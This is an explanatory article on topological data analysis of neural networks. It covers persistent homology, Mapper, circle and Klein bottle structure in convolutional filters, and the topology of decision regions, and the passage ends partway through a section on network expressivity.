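# Topological data analysis of neural network activations and weights

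## What persistent homology measures and what it is applied to in a network

Topological data analysis is a family of methods for describing the shape of a data set, including how many separate pieces it has, whether it closes into loops, and whether it encloses hollow spaces. The methods come from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties of shapes that don't change under stretching or bending. For example, stretching can't turn a 0 into an 8, because that would take gluing. Since about 2018, researchers have applied these methods to trained neural networks, mostly using persistent homology, which counts holes over a range of scales, and Mapper, which draws a data set as a graph. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts the literature by whether it examines a network's architecture, its input and output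 spaces, its internal activations and weights, or its training. The activations and weights category has the most papers.

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points end up with different internal numbers, even when they behave almost identically. Distances and holes do not depend on which neuron carries what, so they allow a comparison that individual numbers do not. Some shapes are also plausible in advance. A repeating quantity, such as the day of the week, fits naturally on a circle, and the essay *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found language-model features for weekdays and months arranged in circles. A classifier that must pick out a ring-shaped class needs a region with a hole in it. Averages and straight-line fits could miss such structure. The main dispute about the field is whether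 they do in practice, since most topological measurements of a network have an alternative that takes less computation.

### What in a network has a shape

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a learned number called a weight, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer's activations form a vector, so 1,000 images fed through a layer of 512 neurons give 1,000 points in a 512-dimensional space. Transformers, the networks behind language models, work on sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words) and add attention. For each token, a component called an attention head computes attention weights over the tokens in the text. These weights sum to one and set how much information the head takes from each token. Training adjusts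 the learned numbers to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

Topologists have found six kinds of object in this machinery to study.

| Object | Points or vertices | What the threshold runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud of inputs | One activation vector per input, at a chosen layer | Distance between vectors |
| Cloud of neurons | One neuron per point, described by its activations on many inputs or by its incoming weights | Distance, often derived from correlation |
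| Weight graph | Neurons, joined by the network's connections | Size of the weight, usually heaviest first |
| Attention graph | Tokens of one text, joined by attention | Attention weight |
| Decision boundary | Inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score | Distance between inputs |
| Loss surface | Settings of all the learned numbers | Height of the loss |

The table omits the network's unweighted graph because its homology carries almost no information. As Ballester and colleagues explain, the graph of a fully connected network has one connected piece, and its number of independent loops is the number of connections minus the number of neurons plus one. For example, a network with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 neurons has 10 neurons, 22 connections and 13 loops. Training doesn't change these counts, so any information about what the network has learned has to come from the weights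 or the activations.

### From points to a barcode

Persistent homology joins nearby points into a simplicial complex, because a finite set of points has no loops of its own. A simplicial complex is a shape built from points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues. Its Betti numbers count its connected pieces (β0), loops (β1) and enclosed voids (β2). A circle has β0 = 1, β1 = 1 and β2 = 0. The surface of a doughnut has β0 = 1, β1 = 2 and β2 = 1, with one loop around the ring and another around the tube.

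The counting is linear algebra. In the simplest version, a k-chain is a collection of k-dimensional pieces, and two copies of the same piece cancel. The boundary map ∂k sends each piece to the sum of its faces, so an edge goes to its two endpoints and a triangle to its three edges. A cycle is a chain whose boundary cancels to zero. Some cycles merely surround something that the complex has already filled in, and these do not count as holes, which gives

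βk = dim ker ∂k − dim im ∂k+1.

Three edges that form a triangle have a boundary in which each corner appears twice and cancels. The edges therefore make a cycle, and β1 = 1. Adding the filled triangle makes the cycle a boundary, so β1 drops to 0.

Which points should count as nearby? The usual answer for activations is the Vietoris–Rips complex. For a point cloud X with distance d, the complex at threshold t contains every non-empty subset σ whose points all lie within t of one another:

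VR_t(X) = {σ ⊆ X : d(x, y) ≤ t for all x, y in σ}.

Persistent homology tracks holes across a range of t because no single value is right for every data set. As t rises, the complex gains simplices and never loses any, so the complexes form a nested sequence called a filtration. Each hole appears at one threshold (its birth) and disappears at another (its death). The list of births and deaths is called a barcode when drawn as bars and a persistence diagram when drawn as points in the plane. H0 denotes the part for connected pieces and H1 the part for loops.

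The four corners of a unit square illustrate the whole procedure. At t = 0 there are four isolated points, so four H0 bars begin. Nothing changes until t = 1, when all four sides enter together. Any three of them connect the points into one piece, which ends three H0 bars. The remaining H0 bar never ends, because that piece has nothing to merge with. The fourth side closes a loop, which begins an H1 bar. At t = √2 (about 1.414), the two diagonals enter. Every pair of corners now lies within the threshold, so all four triangles enter as well. The two triangles on either side of a diagonal have the square's outline as their combined boundary, because the shared diagonal cancels, so the H1 bar ends at √2.

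Conventions differ on what t measures. Some authors grow balls around the points and index the filtration by radius, which halves every number above, so the convention matters when comparing published thresholds. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026), a paper on telling cause from effect in paired data, states this factor of two explicitly.

### H0 is a spanning tree

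The H0 half of that calculation can be done without topology, using Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm goes through all pairwise distances from shortest to longest and accepts an edge only if it links two pieces that are still separate. The accepted edges form a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that links all the points. Each accepted edge merges two pieces and so ends exactly one H0 bar, at the length of that edge. A cloud of n points therefore has n − 1 finite H0 bars, and their death thresholds are the edge lengths of the tree.

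When some distances are equal, a set of points can have several minimum spanning trees, but they all have the same collection of edge lengths. *TopoSteer* (2026) states this rule and uses the identity to choose layers of a language model for intervention. The unit square, for example, has four minimum spanning trees, one for each side left out, and each has three edges of length 1. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026), a study of quantum phase transitions, points out that these lengths are also the merge heights of single-linkage clustering, an old method that repeatedly joins the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. Ripser, the standard software, computes H0 with Kruskal's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, and uses more demanding algebra only for loops and higher-dimensional features (Bauer, 2019).

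A longer average H0 bar in one layer than in another means a longer average edge in that layer's minimum spanning tree. This can be a good statistic, but simply averaging the nearest-neighbor distances will often capture much of the same information. The shortest edge at each point belongs to a minimum spanning tree (up to ties), so the H0 bars include every point's distance to its nearest neighbor. For weight graphs, where researchers usually add the heaviest connections first, the H0 deaths are the edge weights of the maximum spanning tree.

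### Comparing and summarizing barcodes

Two persistence diagrams are compared by matching their points. A point may also be matched with the diagonal, the line where birth equals death, which treats that hole as noise. The distance between paired points is the larger of the changes in birth and death. The bottleneck distance is the largest of these values in the matching that makes that largest value as small as possible. Wasserstein distances raise the values to a chosen power and sum them over all pairs, so many small differences add up. For example, a second square with sides of 1.1 has a loop that lasts from 1.1 to about 1.556. Matching it with the first square's loop gives a value of 0.141, the change in death, while matching both loops with the diagonal would give 0.228, so the bottleneck distance for H1 is 0.141.

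That number is also the largest change in any pairwise distance, here the change in the length of the diagonals, and a stability theorem guarantees that the diagrams could not have differed by more. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the original version, for functions: if two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, the diagrams of their sublevel sets (the places where a function is at or below a threshold) differ by at most ε in bottleneck distance. This version is suited to loss surfaces. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, extended a similar result for Vietoris–Rips complexes from finite point clouds to a much larger class of spaces. It states that the bottleneck distance between two diagrams is at most twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the spaces, which measures how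 closely two sets of points can correspond. If the points move so that no pairwise distance changes by more than ε, no bar has to shift an endpoint by more than ε.

Stability protects against small errors in every point but offers little protection against a single outlier. If a fifth point is added at the center of the unit square, about 0.707 from each corner, it connects to all four corners at that threshold. When the sides enter at t = 1, each completes a triangle that fills at once, so the square's H1 bar disappears. Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, warn that filtrations based on distance to the point cloud are very sensitive to outliers, and recommend averaging the distance to several neighbors instead.

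Persistence diagrams vary in size and cannot be used directly in a regression, so most studies reduce them to a persistence summary. *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* reviews the common ones. Total persistence is the sum of the bar lengths. For the unit square, it is 3 for the finite H0 bars and 0.414 for the H1 bar. Persistent entropy treats each length as a share of the total and measures how evenly the lengths are spread. A Betti curve plots the number of bars present at each threshold. It is easy to average over many diagrams but does not distinguish individual holes. For example, a bar from 1 to 2 followed by another from 2 to 3 gives the same curve as a single bar from 1 to 3. Persistence landscapes turn each bar into a triangular bump whose height reflects its length, then record the highest bump at every threshold, the second highest, and so on. They keep all the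 information in the diagram but produce a much longer vector.

### The cost of loops

Computing H0 takes little computation. Computing H1 involves triangles, and n points have up to n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of them, which is about 1.3 billion for 2,000 points and 167 billion for 10,000. In the worst case, standard matrix reduction takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simplices. Efficient programs avoid building most of the matrix. On a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory, Bauer's program computed H1 for 2,000 points in 2.4 seconds with under 100 MB, while another program, Eirene, took 95 seconds and 8 GB. Bauer also computed homology up to voids (H2) for 50,000 points sampled from a torus, but only by stopping the filtration at a distance of 0.15, when points on the torus lie up to several units apart.

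Most H1 studies of networks therefore use at most a few thousand points, and many papers compute only H0. Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Flood Complex*, write that the computation required has largely limited topological work in machine learning to connectivity. Subsampling is the usual workaround, but it irreversibly loses any feature smaller than the gaps between the sampled points. Their construction builds a complex on a small set of landmarks and uses the full point cloud to decide when each simplex enters. On three-dimensional objects, it handled several million points and computed features up to voids (H2). The method uses a Delaunay triangulation, whose worst-case size grows roughly as the number of landmarks raised to half the dimension, so it is impractical for a layer of several hundred neurons.

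*Topological Steering* (2026) gives the practical method for activations, which is to reduce their dimension first, use the Vietoris–Rips complex because it needs only pairwise distances, and compute homology only up to a fixed degree. The barcode then describes the reduced point cloud, so a loop in the discarded directions will not appear in it.

### Geometry in the barcode

A barcode reflects the geometry of a space as well as its topology, so short bars can carry information even when they don't correspond to real holes. Bubenik, Hull and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent homology detects curvature*, sampled 1,000 points at a time from disks of radius 1 cut from surfaces of different constant curvature, between −2 (saddle-like) and 2 (sphere-like). The disks all have the same topology, since each can be stretched into any other and none has a hole. A regression on the H0 and H1 barcodes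 still recovered the curvature with a root mean squared error of 0.017, compared with about 1.15 for always guessing zero.

The same team ran a test that bears on whether the barcode reflects only the spread of distances. They replaced the pairwise distances in each sample with their ranks, which makes the list of values the same for every curvature. The error rose to 0.171, still far better than guessing. No average or histogram of the ranks could distinguish one curvature from another, so the barcode was capturing how the distances fit together. This favors persistent homology over the simplest statistics, though it is not evidence about topology in the strict sense.

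Turkeš and colleagues repeated the curvature experiment with 500 points per disk and found that predictions got worse when they kept only the ten longest bars, because the many short bars together were informative. A simple classifier on the H0 lifespans alone also did well, which means that the edge lengths of a spanning tree were enough. They also detected convexity, using a purpose-built filtration that adds the points of a shape in order of their distance from a chosen line. A shape is convex exactly when every such line gives a single H0 bar. If a line crosses a dent, the shape starts out in two pieces. The second longest bar is therefore enough to show whether a shape is convex, whereas predicting curvature took many short bars, so there is no general rule about which bar lengths are informative.

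Sampling density affects barcodes as much as curvature does. For points drawn evenly from a D-dimensional region, typical nearest-neighbor distances shrink like n^(−1/D), and the H0 bars shrink with them. Halving the length of the bars takes about four times as many points in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reviews methods that use this relationship to estimate fractal dimension from H0. The same relationship makes layers harder to compare, because a change in H0 may reflect a change in dimension, density or scale. Doubling every activation, for example, doubles the length of every bar. The results also depend on the choice of distance. Two clusters in the same direction from the origin, one ten times as far out as the other, are separate pieces under Euclidean distance but a single piece under cosine distance, which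 compares only directions. In noisy high-dimensional data, ordinary barcodes can fail to show a loop that exists.

### Mapper and its free choices

Unlike persistent homology, which produces a list of topological features, Mapper represents the data as a graph. Singh, Memoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced it in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* as partial clustering guided by functions on the data. The user picks a function, called the lens or filter, that assigns one or two numbers to each point, and covers its range with overlapping intervals. A clustering algorithm then runs separately on the points whose values fall in each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are joined by an edge when their clusters share points.

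Mapper can be applied to points on a circle, with height as the lens and three overlapping intervals. The top and bottom intervals each contain one arc, and the middle interval contains two, one on the left and one on the right. The resulting graph has four nodes joined in a ring, so the loop is visible. If the clustering algorithm is slightly looser and merges the left and right arcs, the same data produce a line of three nodes and the loop disappears.

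Mapper's sensitivity to its settings is a known weakness. *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) traces it to the choice of filter, cover, clustering method and metric, and *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (2020) notes that instability in the clustering step generally makes the whole graph unstable. Mapper lacks the simple stability guarantee that barcodes have. It has still produced memorable pictures of networks, including rings of image filters related to the Klein bottle that topologists had earlier found in patches of photographs. A Mapper graph is trustworthy to the extent that its features survive reasonable changes in the settings.

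### Probes, components, dictionaries and controls

Three simpler or more common methods serve as the competition.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe can predict the tense of a sentence on new inputs, that information is available along some direction in the layer, though the network may not use it. A probe can also recover a weekday's angle on a circle if it is trained to predict the sine and cosine of the day's position in the week. However, the researcher must first choose weekdays as the target, whereas computing a barcode requires no guess about what a loop represents.

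Principal component analysis (PCA) also requires no such guess. It finds the direction along which a cloud varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If a layer arranges the weekdays in a large flat circle, a plot of the first two components will show it. Topology is more useful when a loop is small compared with other sources of variation, or bends through many dimensions.

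A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f1d1 + f2d2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and training keeps the reconstruction close while pushing most of the coefficients f to zero. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the raw weights and activations of language models yield limited insight without such a dictionary, but that the dictionary has no usable geometry of its own. On this view, topology complements the autoencoder by organizing the features it has found.

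These comparisons mean little without controls. A shuffled control destroys the structure in question, preserves everything else as far as possible, and repeats the measurement. One version permutes each neuron's activations independently across inputs, which keeps each neuron's values but removes the relations between neurons. If the longest H1 bar in the real data is longer than any bar in 99 shuffles, chance alone would produce that result about one time in a hundred. This is a weak test, however, because any correlation between neurons can make the real data differ from the shuffles. A stricter test compares the activations with random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Those points preserve everything that PCA uses, so a loop that stands out against them is stronger evidence of structure that PCA would miss.

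A matched baseline is a simpler predictor that gets the same data, the same split between training and test, and the same amount of tuning. Turkeš and colleagues provide a decent example. For counting holes, they used 1,000 point clouds from 20 shapes and compared barcodes with classifiers trained on the distance matrices and with PointNet, a network designed for point clouds. The barcodes performed better, even after rotations and added noise, but they note that they did not test against the best specialized method for each task. For networks, a fair baseline depends on the claim. It could be nearest-neighbor distances for an H0 summary, or a PCA plot or a sine-and-cosine probe for a circle.

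## Circles and Klein bottles in convolutional filters, 2008 onward

In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008) studied 3 × 3-pixel patches of photographs and modeled the most common high-contrast patterns as a Klein bottle, a closed surface related to the surface of a doughnut. Researchers who looked for shapes in the weights of image classifiers ten years later already had this one in mind. Convolutional networks also work on small patches. They slide a grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image, and at each position multiply the weights by the pixels underneath and add up the results. A filter responds most strongly to a patch with its own pattern of light and dark, so one might expect a trained network's filters to resemble common patches.

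### Common patches in photographs

The photographs came from Groningen, in the Netherlands, and the surrounding countryside. Carlsson (2009) recounts in *Topology and data* that Lee, Mumford and Pedersen drew 5,000 patches at random from each photograph and kept the 20% with the most contrast, because nearly uniform patches would otherwise dominate. They then subtracted each patch's average brightness and rescaled its contrast to one. These two steps leave seven of the nine degrees of freedom, so about 4.5 million patches became points on a seven-dimensional sphere.

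The points are spread very unevenly. According to 2003 figures given in *From the Topology of Natural Images to Topological CNNs* (Sheng, 2026), half of the patches occupy less than 6% of the sphere's volume, and they gather around blurred edges between a dark side and a light side. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) notes that Lee and her co-authors had already modeled these edges as an annulus, a thickened circle, so the circle was partly known before anyone computed a barcode.

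To isolate the crowded regions, the 2008 team used a density filter. For a chosen number k, they measured the distance from each point x to its k-th nearest neighbor νk(x),

δk(x) = d(x, νk(x)),

and kept a fixed percentage of points with the smallest distances. A large k smooths the density over a wide neighborhood, and a small k preserves finer detail. With k = 300 and the densest 30% of a 50,000-patch sample, H1 had one long bar. With k = 15 and the same percentage, it had five. Carlsson reports that both results recurred when the team changed the sample and the landmark points used for the computation.

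The single bar corresponds to the primary circle, an edge rotating through all angles. The five bars correspond to three circles, the primary circle and two secondary ones. One secondary circle runs from an edge with its light side on the right to a light vertical stripe, then to an edge with its light side on the left, then to a dark vertical stripe, and back to the start. The other runs through the corresponding horizontal edges and stripes. Each secondary circle crosses the primary circle twice, and the secondary circles never meet each other. The four crossings divide the figure into eight arcs, which gives 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 independent loops. *Nudged Elastic Band in Topological Data Analysis* (2011) also recovered this figure, by lowering a density threshold, as did *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal $\mathbb{Z}$-Bundles* (2018), by assigning angles to the patches.

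The stripes may be only vertical and horizontal because of the pixel grid or because upright objects are common. Lecture slides from LTCC, a London mathematics teaching center, quote a test with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The preference stayed with true vertical and horizontal, which suggests that gravity matters more than the grid.

### The surface that contains the circles

All of these patches belong to a family with two angles. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, write it as

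F(θ1, θ2)(x, y) = t sin θ2 + (2t² − 1) cos θ2, where t = x cos θ1 + y sin θ1,

and x and y run from −1 to 1 across the patch. The angle θ1 sets the orientation, and θ2 turns an edge into a stripe and back. Setting θ2 to 90 degrees gives the primary circle. Fixing θ1 at 0 or 90 degrees and varying θ2 gives the secondary circles.

Two independent angles would normally describe the surface of a doughnut. Here, however, a half turn combined with a reversal of θ2 gives back the same patch:

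F(θ1 + π, −θ2) = F(θ1, θ2).

This identification, with its reversal, produces a Klein bottle, which cannot fit into three-dimensional space without passing through itself.

The evidence for the whole surface is weaker than the evidence for the circles. Under mod-2 arithmetic, a Klein bottle has one void (β2 = 1), but loosening the density filter did not reveal one. The team reasoned that diagonal stripes were too rare to show up, so they picked 30 points from that part of the theoretical surface and added the nearest real patches to their sample. The void appeared only after this addition, when the barcodes gave β0 = 1, β1 = 2 and β2 = 1. A torus has the same numbers, but a second calculation modulo 3 favored the Klein bottle. A concentration estimate in *Move Schedules* (2021) gives separate support: about 60% of high-contrast patches lie near the model surface, in a region that covers about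 21% of the sphere.

### The same shapes in trained filters

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to filters. They trained 100 small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits to about 99% test accuracy. Each network had 64 filters in its first layer, giving 6,400 points in nine dimensions. They mean-centered and rescaled each filter, then kept the densest 30% with k = 200, which left 1,920 points. The barcode had one long H1 bar, and a Mapper graph formed a ring of rotating edges. The circle also appeared in the first layer of four other network configurations.

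Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were mixed.

| Networks and layer | Filters | Densest share kept | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1, 100 networks | 6,400 | 30% | One circle |
| MNIST, layer 2, 100 networks | 204,800 | 10% | A very weak circle |
| CIFAR-10 in gray, layer 1, 100 networks | 6,400 | 50% | Five clusters, no clear circle |
| CIFAR-10 in gray, layer 2, 100 networks | 204,800 | 10% | One circle |
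| CIFAR-10 in color, layer 1, 60 networks | 11,520 | 14% | One circle |
| The same filters | 11,520 | 35% | Three circles |
| CIFAR-10 in color, no pooling step, layer 1, 82 networks | 11,808 | 32% | Two circles, one of them unfamiliar |

The three circles in the color networks match the photographs most closely. The two-circle result did not come from the photograph model. Of its two circles, the primary circle was the weaker, and the stronger one combined lines, edges and other patterns the researchers had not seen before.

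They also followed the filters through early training. In the grayscale networks, the circle appeared in the first layer after 400 training steps, broke apart at 500, and began to appear in the second layer at 2,000. In the color networks, it appeared at 300 steps, broke apart at 500, and returned at 1,500 with some structure inside it. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018), in *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, describe the grayscale experiment differently, reporting a recognizable circle from 200 steps until roughly 900 and then a gradual shift toward the secondary patterns. The timing depends a good deal on how someone reads the Mapper graphs, because most of them are filled sheets in which the circle shows up only in the color coding for how many filters each node contains.

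VGG16, a deeper network trained on the large ImageNet collection, had too few first-layer filters to analyze, but Mapper showed the primary circle as the dominant structure in layers 2 to 12. Layer 13 had a different dominant circle, and several deeper layers also contained patterns that do not lie on the Klein bottle. In the slightly deeper VGG19, that other circle was already dominant at layer 5. Here too the second paper gives a more cautious account, reporting exactly a primary circle only in the first two layers analyzed, with bullseyes and crossed lines among the later patterns.

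### Does the circle help a network generalize?

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson argued that a simple shape in a network's weights is a sign that the network has learned something general. They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that they shrank and converted to grayscale. Networks whose first-layer filters were fixed at evenly spaced points on the primary circle reached 28% accuracy on SVHN. Networks with fixed random filters reached 12%, and ordinary networks reached 11%, close to random guessing among ten digits. All three kinds reached about 99% on MNIST.

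Each figure is an average of three runs, with no measure of spread, and 28% accuracy is still poor for digit recognition. More importantly, evenly spaced points on the primary circle are edge detectors at many angles, so the result supports building edge detectors into the first layer but does not test whether the closed loop matters. Testing that would require a comparison with other sensible sets of edge filters.

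Their other evidence has similar gaps. A network trained on SVHN scored 54% on MNIST, and the longest H1 bar of SVHN-trained filters was 1.27, against 1.10 for MNIST, but the two data sets differ in many ways. Bar length also correlated with test accuracy during training, but many properties of a network change as it trains, and most of them would correlate with accuracy.

A further experiment gave networks the responses of 64 fixed filters as additional input. Filters from the primary circle helped most, followed by filters from the Klein bottle, and both did better than random filters. The circle filters made training about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN. In the second paper, a similar design with 16 angles raised the accuracy of MNIST-trained networks on SVHN from roughly 10% to 22%.

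### Density filters, pooling and simpler descriptions

Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson call density filtering crucial, because a few outliers can otherwise ruin the topological model. But it leaves the analyst a lot of freedom. The share of filters kept ranged from 10% to 50% and k from 10 to 200, and neither paper gives a rule for choosing them in advance. In the color networks, keeping 35% of the filters instead of 14% and using a smaller k turned one circle into three. Density measures how common a filter is, but a rare filter could matter more to the network's output than a common one.

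Pooling filters from many networks could also produce a circle that no single network learned. If each network learned edges at a few random angles, 100 networks together would cover the whole circle. Results from single networks partly address this problem. Mapper found the circle among the 2,048 second-layer filters of one grayscale CIFAR-10 network, and the VGG16 results also come from one network. However, the clear barcode for that CIFAR-10 layer required filters from all 100 networks, and the VGG16 results are Mapper graphs without barcodes.

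PCA would probably have found the primary circle. Every filter on it is a mixture of two fixed filters, a horizontal ramp and a vertical ramp, so the circle lies in a plane. For photographs, *Topology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Interleaving Optimization* (2022) plots the first two principal components, and the plot shows a clear primary circle with the secondary circles flattened into lines across it. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used the first two components as their Mapper lenses, partly because these often gave the best-looking graphs.

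Rescaling can also create a circle by itself. Suppose the filters formed a Gaussian cloud, with no hole, whose variance lay mostly and equally along the two ramps. Rescaling every filter to length one would push most of them onto a ring, and the density filter would remove many of the rest. H1 would then have a long bar. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to put random filters with the same covariance through the same steps.

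The three-circle result is harder to explain this way. After rescaling, the densest part of a Gaussian cloud centered on the origin can look like two opposite clusters, a circle, or a higher-dimensional sphere, but it cannot have the five independent loops found in the three-circle model. The three circles therefore contain information that the covariance does not, which makes them the best evidence in these studies for the value of topological analysis.

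Even the entire Klein bottle fits in five linear components, because the formula for F contains only x, y, x², xy and y², apart from a constant that subtracting the mean removes. *From Loops to Klein Bottles*, a post by one of the designers of the topological layers described below, points out that a plot of two or three components cannot display the surface accurately. But once the formula is known, anyone can fit θ1 and θ2 to each filter and plot the angles without computing a barcode, so persistent homology was most useful for suggesting what to fit.

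Gabor filters, which are waves at a chosen angle under a bell-shaped envelope, give nearly the same description. Computer-vision researchers used them long before deep networks. Love and colleagues show that removing the envelope and tying the wavelength to the phase gives sin(πt/2) in place of t for edges, and −cos(πt) in place of 2t² − 1 for stripes. Each pair of functions agrees at t = −1, 0 and 1, so an upright edge or stripe sampled at three pixel positions is identical in both families. Fourier analysis would likewise describe each filter by the direction and phase of a wave. The topological work added a reason to choose one two-parameter family out of the five-parameter Gabor family.

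The shape may also come more from the input than from the network's processing of it. *Alpha shapes in kernel density estimation* (2023) found that patches of MNIST digits cover different regions of the Klein bottle depending on the digit.

### Layers and weight priors built from the shapes

Love and colleagues built the circle and the Klein bottle into networks using two kinds of layer. One has fixed filters taken from evenly spaced points on either shape. The other has trainable weights but links two channels only if their assigned points lie close together on the shape. A network combining both kinds for the Klein bottle reached 30% accuracy when trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, compared with 10% for a conventional network. It reached over 60% when trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST. The topological networks also learned faster from 1,000 training images and were less affected by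 artificial noise.

For video, the team used filters in which a Klein bottle pattern stays still, slides or rotates. On UCF-101, which has 13,320 clips of human actions, a 12-layer network whose first layer used these filters reached 70% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while the conventional version reached 55%. In a transfer test between two other video collections, the network with these filters scored about 65% and the conventional one 52%, but the test set had only 29 videos, so the difference is about four videos.

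All models used the same training settings, which is simple and even-handed but doesn't show how a separately tuned conventional network would perform. The comparison with Gabor filters is more informative because it tests whether the Klein bottle is a better choice than another set of edges and stripes. The Klein bottle filters performed similarly or better, but the team tried only one Gabor set, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, and it was a weak baseline. Its 16 parameter settings produce only eight distinct filters, because a half turn maps the set onto itself, and all eight are diagonal. The experiments show that fixed, well-chosen filters can help small networks, but provide much less evidence about whether the filters need to come from a Klein bottle.

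Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, propose a more flexible version. A weight prior is a probability distribution over a network's weights, chosen before training. Earlier researchers had reported faster training with priors based on Gabor filters. Beketov and Snopov suggest using a variational autoencoder to learn a smooth distribution of useful filters on a known surface. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each input to a random point in a small space and reconstructs the input from that point. Theirs draws a point in the plane and then maps the plane onto a Klein bottle.

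The researchers have not yet shown that such a prior improves an image classifier. They had difficulty learning the filters themselves with shallow autoencoders, so they used 100,000 artificial images instead. Each image shows a circle on a square whose edges are joined to form a Klein bottle. Their model reconstructed these images better than a model with a torus as its internal space, but worse than one with an ordinary plane. Its reconstructions preserved the barcode about as well as those of the plane model, and its internal codes were less spread out.

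## The topology of decision boundaries and its link to adversarial examples, 2014 onward

Decision regions are a property of a network's behavior, unlike loops in convolutional filters, which are a property of its weights. Two networks with very different weights can therefore have the same decision regions. Suppose a network for a two-class problem computes a single number F(x) and assigns x to one class when F(x) is positive and to the other when it is negative. The inputs assigned to each class form a decision region, and the decision boundary is the set where F(x) = 0.

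If one class fills a disc and the other class surrounds it, the disc has β0 = 1 and β1 = 0. The surrounding region has β0 = 1 and β1 = 1, because a loop around the disc can't shrink to a point without crossing it. The boundary is a circle, which also has β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. If the first class also fills a second, separate disc, the surrounding region's β1 rises to 2 and the boundary becomes two circles, with β0 = 2 and β1 = 2.

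### What networks can express

Most of the theory is about which Betti numbers a given architecture's decision regions can have. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, studied ReLU networks, whose neurons leave positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They gave a new proof that if no hidden layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, every decision region is either empty or unbounded. A network with two inputs and hidden layers of two neurons therefore can't enclose a disc, however many layers it has. With two inputs and a single hidden layer of three neurons, a network can enclose one region, such as a hexagon, but apart from exceptional cases it can't enclose two separate regions of the same class.

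Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, had earlier compared deep and shallow networks by adding up all the Betti numbers of the positive region. For n inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons that use the arctangent as their nonlinear function, this sum grows no faster than (n + h)^(n+2), which is polynomial in h. For deep networks, they constructed examples with l hidden layers of two neurons each and

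β0 ≥ 2^(l−1) + 1.

With a single input, 20 arctangent neurons in one hidden layer can produce at most 20 separate positive intervals. Arranged in ten layers of two, they can produce at least 513.

The extra pieces come from folding. Bianchini and Scarselli illustrate this with the map t(x1, x2) = (1 − 2x1², 1 − 2x2²), which sends each quarter of the square [−1, 1]² onto the whole square. If a later step draws one disc on the square, the original inputs contain four copies of it, one in each quarter. Applying t twice gives 16 copies, and three times gives 64. Bianchini and Scarselli could not prove the polynomial limit for one hidden layer of hyperbolic-tangent neurons, even though that function looks very similar, because the question leads to an unsolved problem about polynomial systems.

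In *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Ergen and Grillo (2023) used folding to bound each Betti number separately. For d inputs and hidden layers of widths n1 to nL, they constructed ReLU networks whose β0 grows at least in proportion to M^d · nL, where M is the product of 2⌊nℓ/2d⌋ over every hidden layer except the last. With two inputs and layers of eight neurons, each additional layer multiplies this bound by 16. For a fixed number of layers, their upper bounds are polynomial in the width. However, even two hidden layers can reach any chosen Betti numbers if they are wide enough.

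An upper bound applies to every network of a given architecture, trained or not, whereas a lower bound shows only that suitable weights exist. Ergen and Grillo chose such weights by hand, and although small changes to them preserve the topology, training may never come near them. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) instead examines 50 networks of each architecture with random weights. The Betti numbers of the boundary hardly changed with width in shallow networks but varied more in deep ones. Random weights are closer to practice than hand-chosen ones, but they still describe networks before training.

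### How large a network the data require

In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018) trained ReLU networks with one to six layers on data whose topology they knew, using 100 random starts for each. The data were samples of 5,000 points from mixtures of discs and rings in the plane, ranging from one piece without a hole to 30 pieces with 30 holes. When the first layer was below a certain width, none of the runs learned the data. With one hidden layer, for example, 12 neurons were enough for two discs, but no network with 12 or fewer learned two discs and two rings.

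From these results, Guss and Salakhutdinov conjectured that the largest possible β0 grows at least as fast as h^ℓ for ℓ layers and a first-layer width of h. Ergen and Grillo later proved this. Guss and Salakhutdinov also inferred that a data set needs a width of at least a constant times the ℓ-th root of its β0. This inference is weaker, because a lower bound on what networks can express shows which widths are sufficient but doesn't show that narrower networks must fail.

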